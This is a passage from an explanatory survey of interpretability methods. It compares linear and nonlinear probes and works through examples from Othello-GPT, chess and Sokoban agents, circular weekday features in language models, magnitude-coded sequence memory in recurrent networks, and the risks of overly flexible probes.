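Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of "black" and "white", they used "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. These were the best scores at any layer:

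| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc's colour is a product of two simpler features. Let $o$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

$$\text{colour} = o \cdot t$$

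where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the model encodes ownership along a direction $\mathbf{w}$, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ gives the colour when Black is to move and the opposite colour when White is. Over a whole game the two cases cancel, and no single direction works for both.

This also explains the linear probes' low accuracy. About 53% of squares in the test data are empty. A probe that identifies every empty square and assigns colours at random to the rest would be right on 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares, close to the 75.0% and 79.6% that the two studies found.

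To test whether the model uses ownership, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to flip one disc, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' method, which changes the activations by gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, gave a similar average of 0.12. Their edit probably worked because it also changed ownership. The side to move is fixed in any one position, so changing a disc's colour there means changing its owner, and gradient descent can do that by moving the activations along the ownership direction. A successful edit through a nonlinear probe therefore does not show that the encoding is nonlinear.

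Othello-GPT encodes ownership linearly and colour nonlinearly. Both descriptions are equally true, but ownership is more useful because the rules are the same for both players, so a model that tracks ownership needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a unit that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The unit could be described as encoding distance nonlinearly, or as linearly encoding the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

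Later work supports the choice of labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for "my piece" succeeds even on a single-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

The ownership directions do not explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes decode the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Editing the model's board representation in these positions still changes its predictions as intended, so the model seems to use that representation alongside the simpler rules.

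### Products in chess networks

AlphaZero's input avoids this problem by always showing the board from the point of view of the player to move. A researcher could bring the problem back by using labels that refer to colour. Like "this disc is black", "White's king is unsafe" is a product of whose turn it is and a feature defined relative to the player to move. Labelling whether "the king of the player to move is unsafe" avoids that product.

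Some other concepts are also products of simpler features, such as the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, which McGrath and colleagues could not find in AlphaZero. A researcher could fit one probe to positions with a light-squared bishop and another to positions with a dark-squared bishop. If both succeed where a single probe fitted to all of them fails, the layer has the parts of the concept but does not combine them.

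Being in check may be another case, since Hammersborg and Strümke could detect it only weakly in their 4×5 chess agent. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a linear encoding. Suppose the layer has one channel $k$ that marks the player's king and another, $a$, that marks every square the opponent attacks. The player is in check when the two coincide:

$$\text{check} = \sum_i k_i\,a_i$$

Suppose one channel, $k_i$, is 1 on the king's square and 0 elsewhere, and another, $a_i$, is 1 on each attacked square and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these values over all squares, so it cannot determine whether the king's square is attacked. The next convolution can easily do this with a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(k_i + a_i - 1)$ at every square, which is 1 only where both channels are active. An agent that represents both the king's position and the attacked squares,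 but never needed to combine them, would therefore produce a weak linear score.

Adding every product as an input is not practical for a large network. One AlphaZero layer has 16,384 units and so about 134 million pairs, far too many to fit with 100,000 positions. It is much more manageable to multiply only channels at the same square and use the same weights everywhere:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \mathbf{z}_i^\top W\,\mathbf{z}_i$$

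The 4×5 agent has 32 channels, so the nonlinear probe's $W$ has 528 distinct weights. A linear probe on the whole board has 640 if each layer keeps all 20 squares, so a nonlinear probe can be smaller than a linear one.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts have values that form a loop. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, day $k$ has the activations

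$$\mathbf{z}_k = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\big)$$

with Monday as day 0. Whether a linear probe succeeds here depends on the question. A probe for "is it Wednesday?" can be perfect, because a straight line can cut any one point off from the other six. A linear regression for the day's number, from 0 to 6, reaches an $r^2$ of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but have the numbers furthest apart.

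Adding a single vector can't move every day forward by one, either. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), but adding it to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, and the nearest day is still Thursday. To move every day forward, a researcher has to rotate the activations by 51°.

Any two concepts also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. The circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

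Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of days and months. A sparse autoencoder represents a circle with many separate directions, so someone who looks at these one at a time may see only a "Monday" feature or a "Tuesday" feature. The researchers therefore grouped features with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during tasks that involve counting forward from a day or month, and concluded that the models compute with the circle as a whole.

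They also report that the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B represents time as continuous, so that points between two days also represent times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines another explanation for these points, that the surrounding text shifts the activations for all seven days. The paper takes natural passages that end in a weekday and replaces the last word with each of the seven days, which separates the effect of the day from that of the text before it. If the text explains the points between days, the days still need more than one dimension, but those points need not represent times.

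Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a plane that a linear method can find. The circles contradict only the stricter claim that every concept has one direction. Several linear probes together can therefore recover a circle, but a researcher who reports them separately will miss it.

Bush and colleagues' probes for Sokoban have separate outputs for up, down, left and right. They would work equally well whether the agent represented these four values as unrelated directions in its activations or arranged them in a circle. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues helped to settle this by looking inside the network, where they found that particular channels represent particular directions of movement.

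### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A network can also store several things along the same direction at different scales. Suppose one unit has to remember three symbols, each +1 or −1, and outputs

$$h = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.25\,x_3$$

Every sequence gives a different value:

| $h$ | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
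| $x_2$ | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| $x_3$ | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

A linear probe on this unit can only set a threshold. It identifies the first symbol perfectly, but gets the second right in at most 75% of cases and the third in at most 62.5%. A network can recover all three by taking the sign of $h$ to get $x_1$, subtracting $x_1$, doubling what is left, and repeating.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code like this in trained networks. They trained gated recurrent networks of different sizes to read up to nine random symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The smallest networks closed their gates as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion, because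 reading a later symbol requires peeling off the earlier ones.

They tested three accounts of the memory by editing it and checking whether the network then produced the edited sequence:

| Edit | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a separate linear subspace for each symbol | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Swap a separate linear subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
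| Replace a symbol at its own scale (the onion) | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The networks with 64 units repeat 97% of sequences correctly, so they must store the symbols, but edits based on either linear account cannot change what is stored. The comparison is slightly uneven because the edits in the top row often replaced several symbols at once while the others replaced one, but this cannot explain a gap between 0% and 87%. In large networks, the linear edits and the onion edit both work, so the success of one does not rule out the other.

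Reading a symbol from the onion representation requires a nonlinear probe, but changing one takes only vector addition. In the toy example, adding 1 to $h$ changes the second symbol from −1 to +1, whatever the other symbols are. This is an extreme form of the difference between encoding and decoding directions. The memory is a sum of vectors, but the vectors overlap so much that no linear probe can separate them.

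A game-playing agent with a small recurrent memory could use a similar code. Bush and colleagues' linear probes found little sign of a list of upcoming actions in their Sokoban agent, but the probes would have missed a list stored by magnitude. The agent may not need such a list, since it clearly has a linear map of its plan. Still, only a nonlinear probe or an edit designed for this code could rule one out.

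### Concepts scattered in clusters

Positions that share a concept may also form separate groups in activation space. For example, if a unit outputs the material difference in pawns, the concept "one side is a piece ahead" is present at −3 and +3 but absent at 0, so no single threshold on that output separates positions with the concept from those without it.

In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions for such cases. They replace the direction with a region of latent space, which can have several parts. Their classifier uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activation vectors are, such as

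$$K(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{z}') = e^{-\gamma\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}'\rVert^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the points −3 and +3, which have the concept, each have an average similarity of 0.51 to the examples with the concept (−3 and +3) and 0.41 to the example without it (0). The point 0 has an average similarity of 0.41 to the examples with the concept and 1 to the example without it. Assigning each point to the group with the higher average similarity therefore classifies all three correctly. Instead of the TCAV score, the method reports the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region.

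A region has no single direction that a researcher could use to strengthen the concept. The kernel also depends on the distance between positions, which in a layer with 16,384 units reflects everything that differs between them. Two positions from the same opening might count as similar even if only one has the concept. The researcher may therefore need far more examples, or a smaller set of units to compare.

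Bai and colleagues' concept gradients, also from 2022, keep the idea of measuring how an output depends on a concept but drop the assumption of one direction. Let $f$ be the network's output and $g$ a smooth nonlinear probe for the concept, both as functions of the activations. For a single concept, the measure is

$$\frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The direction $\nabla g$ can change from one position to the next. If the concept and the output are both $z_1z_2$, the measure correctly equals 1 wherever the gradient is not zero.

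Concept gradients, like decoding directions, can point partly towards other features. In the earlier two-unit layer, the probe for the bishop pair was $g = z_1 - z_2$, and the output, $f = z_2$, depended only on material. The concept-gradient formula gives −0.5, although the bishop pair's true effect on the output is zero. A more flexible probe detects more kinds of encoding, but its gradient can still have this problem.

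### What nonlinear probes add in practice

The gain from using a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one varies greatly between studies that tried both. It was about 24 percentage points for the colour of Othello discs. Nonlinear probes added very little for places and dates in Llama 2, or for the movements of mugs in Jeong and colleagues' robot model. McGrath and colleagues fitted only linear probes to their chess agents, as did Hammersborg and Strümke, so we do not know how large the gain would be there.

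A recent study made the comparison on networks trained by reinforcement learning to play a game, although they began as language models. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The best one chose an optimal move in 74% of test positions. Before this training, models that were forced to answer in the same format managed between 0.4% and 8%. The probes had to identify the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat the player must block. At the middle layer of the best model, they had these AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

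| Probe | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| One hidden layer | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The nonlinear probe closed between a seventh and a fifth of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect score. Neither probe's score rose as the model trained, even though the model's play improved greatly. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning changed which features dominate the activations without adding new concepts.

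Part of the nonlinear probe's gain may come from the probe itself. The prompt contains the board, Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, and a network with a hidden layer could learn to spot some threats from the positions of the marks. Nagar and Tan tested their results against shuffled labels, but they used a linear probe. Using a nonlinear probe would not have fixed the test, because no probe can predict shuffled labels on new positions. Training the same nonlinear probe on the raw board would be a more useful comparison.

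The probes may also have been trained on the wrong activations. They used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model writes out its reasoning, so they would miss anything the model works out while writing. Nagar and Tan also copied activations from the model's run on one game position into its run on another. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the first position's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, but the same swap at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The model may therefore represent strategic situations in later layers, despite the low probe scores at the middle layer.

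A network's answers can show that a probe has missed something. Sobotka and colleagues compared probes with language models' answers to direct questions about hidden facts in a game. The probes did better in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, the models had to infer a secret word, and their answers were more accurate than the readings from their activations. The models must have had information that this method did not recover. For this comparison, the researchers used the models' word vectors as directions instead of training a probe, because they thought a trained probe for unordered words would need to be much more complex. The failure may therefore come from those directions, and a trained linear probe might have done better.

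### Does the next layer need a linear encoding?

The main defence of linear probes is that the next layer also starts from weighted sums, so if no weighted sum separates positions with the concept from those without it, no single unit in that layer can detect the concept. On this view, information that only a nonlinear probe can find is present but not yet ready for use. Sobotka and colleagues use only linear probes for a related reason, as they want to study what a model has worked out rather than improve on it.

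Linear probes on Othello-GPT failed when pieces were labelled black or white, but the model does not need colour to find legal moves. When researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, a linear probe found the feature that the model uses. A large gap between linear and nonlinear probe scores can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept.

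A network can use information that a linear probe misses, because it can process that information in several steps. A residual block in AlphaZero has two convolutions with a ReLU between them, which is enough to compute a product such as "the king is here and this square is attacked". The block can use that product in its output even though no linear probe could find it in the block's input. Attention layers multiply activations from different tokens, and the gates in a recurrent network also multiply activations, so these networks can use some products in fewer steps.

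A defender can answer that the product should then appear as a direction in the block's output, where a linear probe will find it. This is often true, and it is a good reason to probe every layer. But the network may compute something that depends on the concept without ever giving the concept a direction of its own. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a ReLU network as a patchwork of linear functions. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is

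$$f(\mathbf{x}) = A_k\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_k$$

where $k$ labels the region. The same holds for the layers after any given point in such a network. The direction that affects the output can therefore change from one region to another. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$ increases along (1, −1) when $z_1$ is larger and along (−1, 1) when $z_2$ is larger. A probe fitted to all positions looks for one direction and may find neither.

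Hammersborg and Strümke offer a different defence, citing Alain and Bengio's early work on probes to argue that deep networks tend to end up with the simplest encoding, a linear one. Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and probed for the classes the networks were trained to predict. A classifier's last layer has to make those classes linearly separable, so it is not surprising that they become easier to separate with depth. The same requirement applies to AlphaZero's preferred moves, but not to a concept such as check, which is not an output and may not be an intermediate step.

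### How much freedom to allow

Nonlinear probes are less restrictive than linear ones, but a very flexible probe can compute the concept from the position by itself. Editing the activations does not solve this problem if the edit is equally flexible. Csordás and colleagues point out that, in principle, any reversible function can turn a layer's activations into a set of features for a researcher to edit.

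Causal abstraction maps parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps those parts between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

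For example, suppose every chess position produces different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can identify the position, work out whether White has the bishop pair, and store the answer in a separate coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate, the reverse map can return the activations of some position for which the network gives the predicted output. The edit then succeeds because of knowledge about bishop pairs that is in the map rather than the network.

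Nonlinear probes can still be useful, but their results depend on how the researcher limits the map. A natural limit is to give the probe the same architecture as the next part of the network, as with the probe modelled on AlphaZero's value head. For a middle layer, this could be two 3×3 convolutions with a ReLU between them, followed by a sum over the board. Such a probe could detect check from separate channels for the king and the attacked squares.

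It would still need the usual controls on the raw input and on an untrained network. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes passed the second control.
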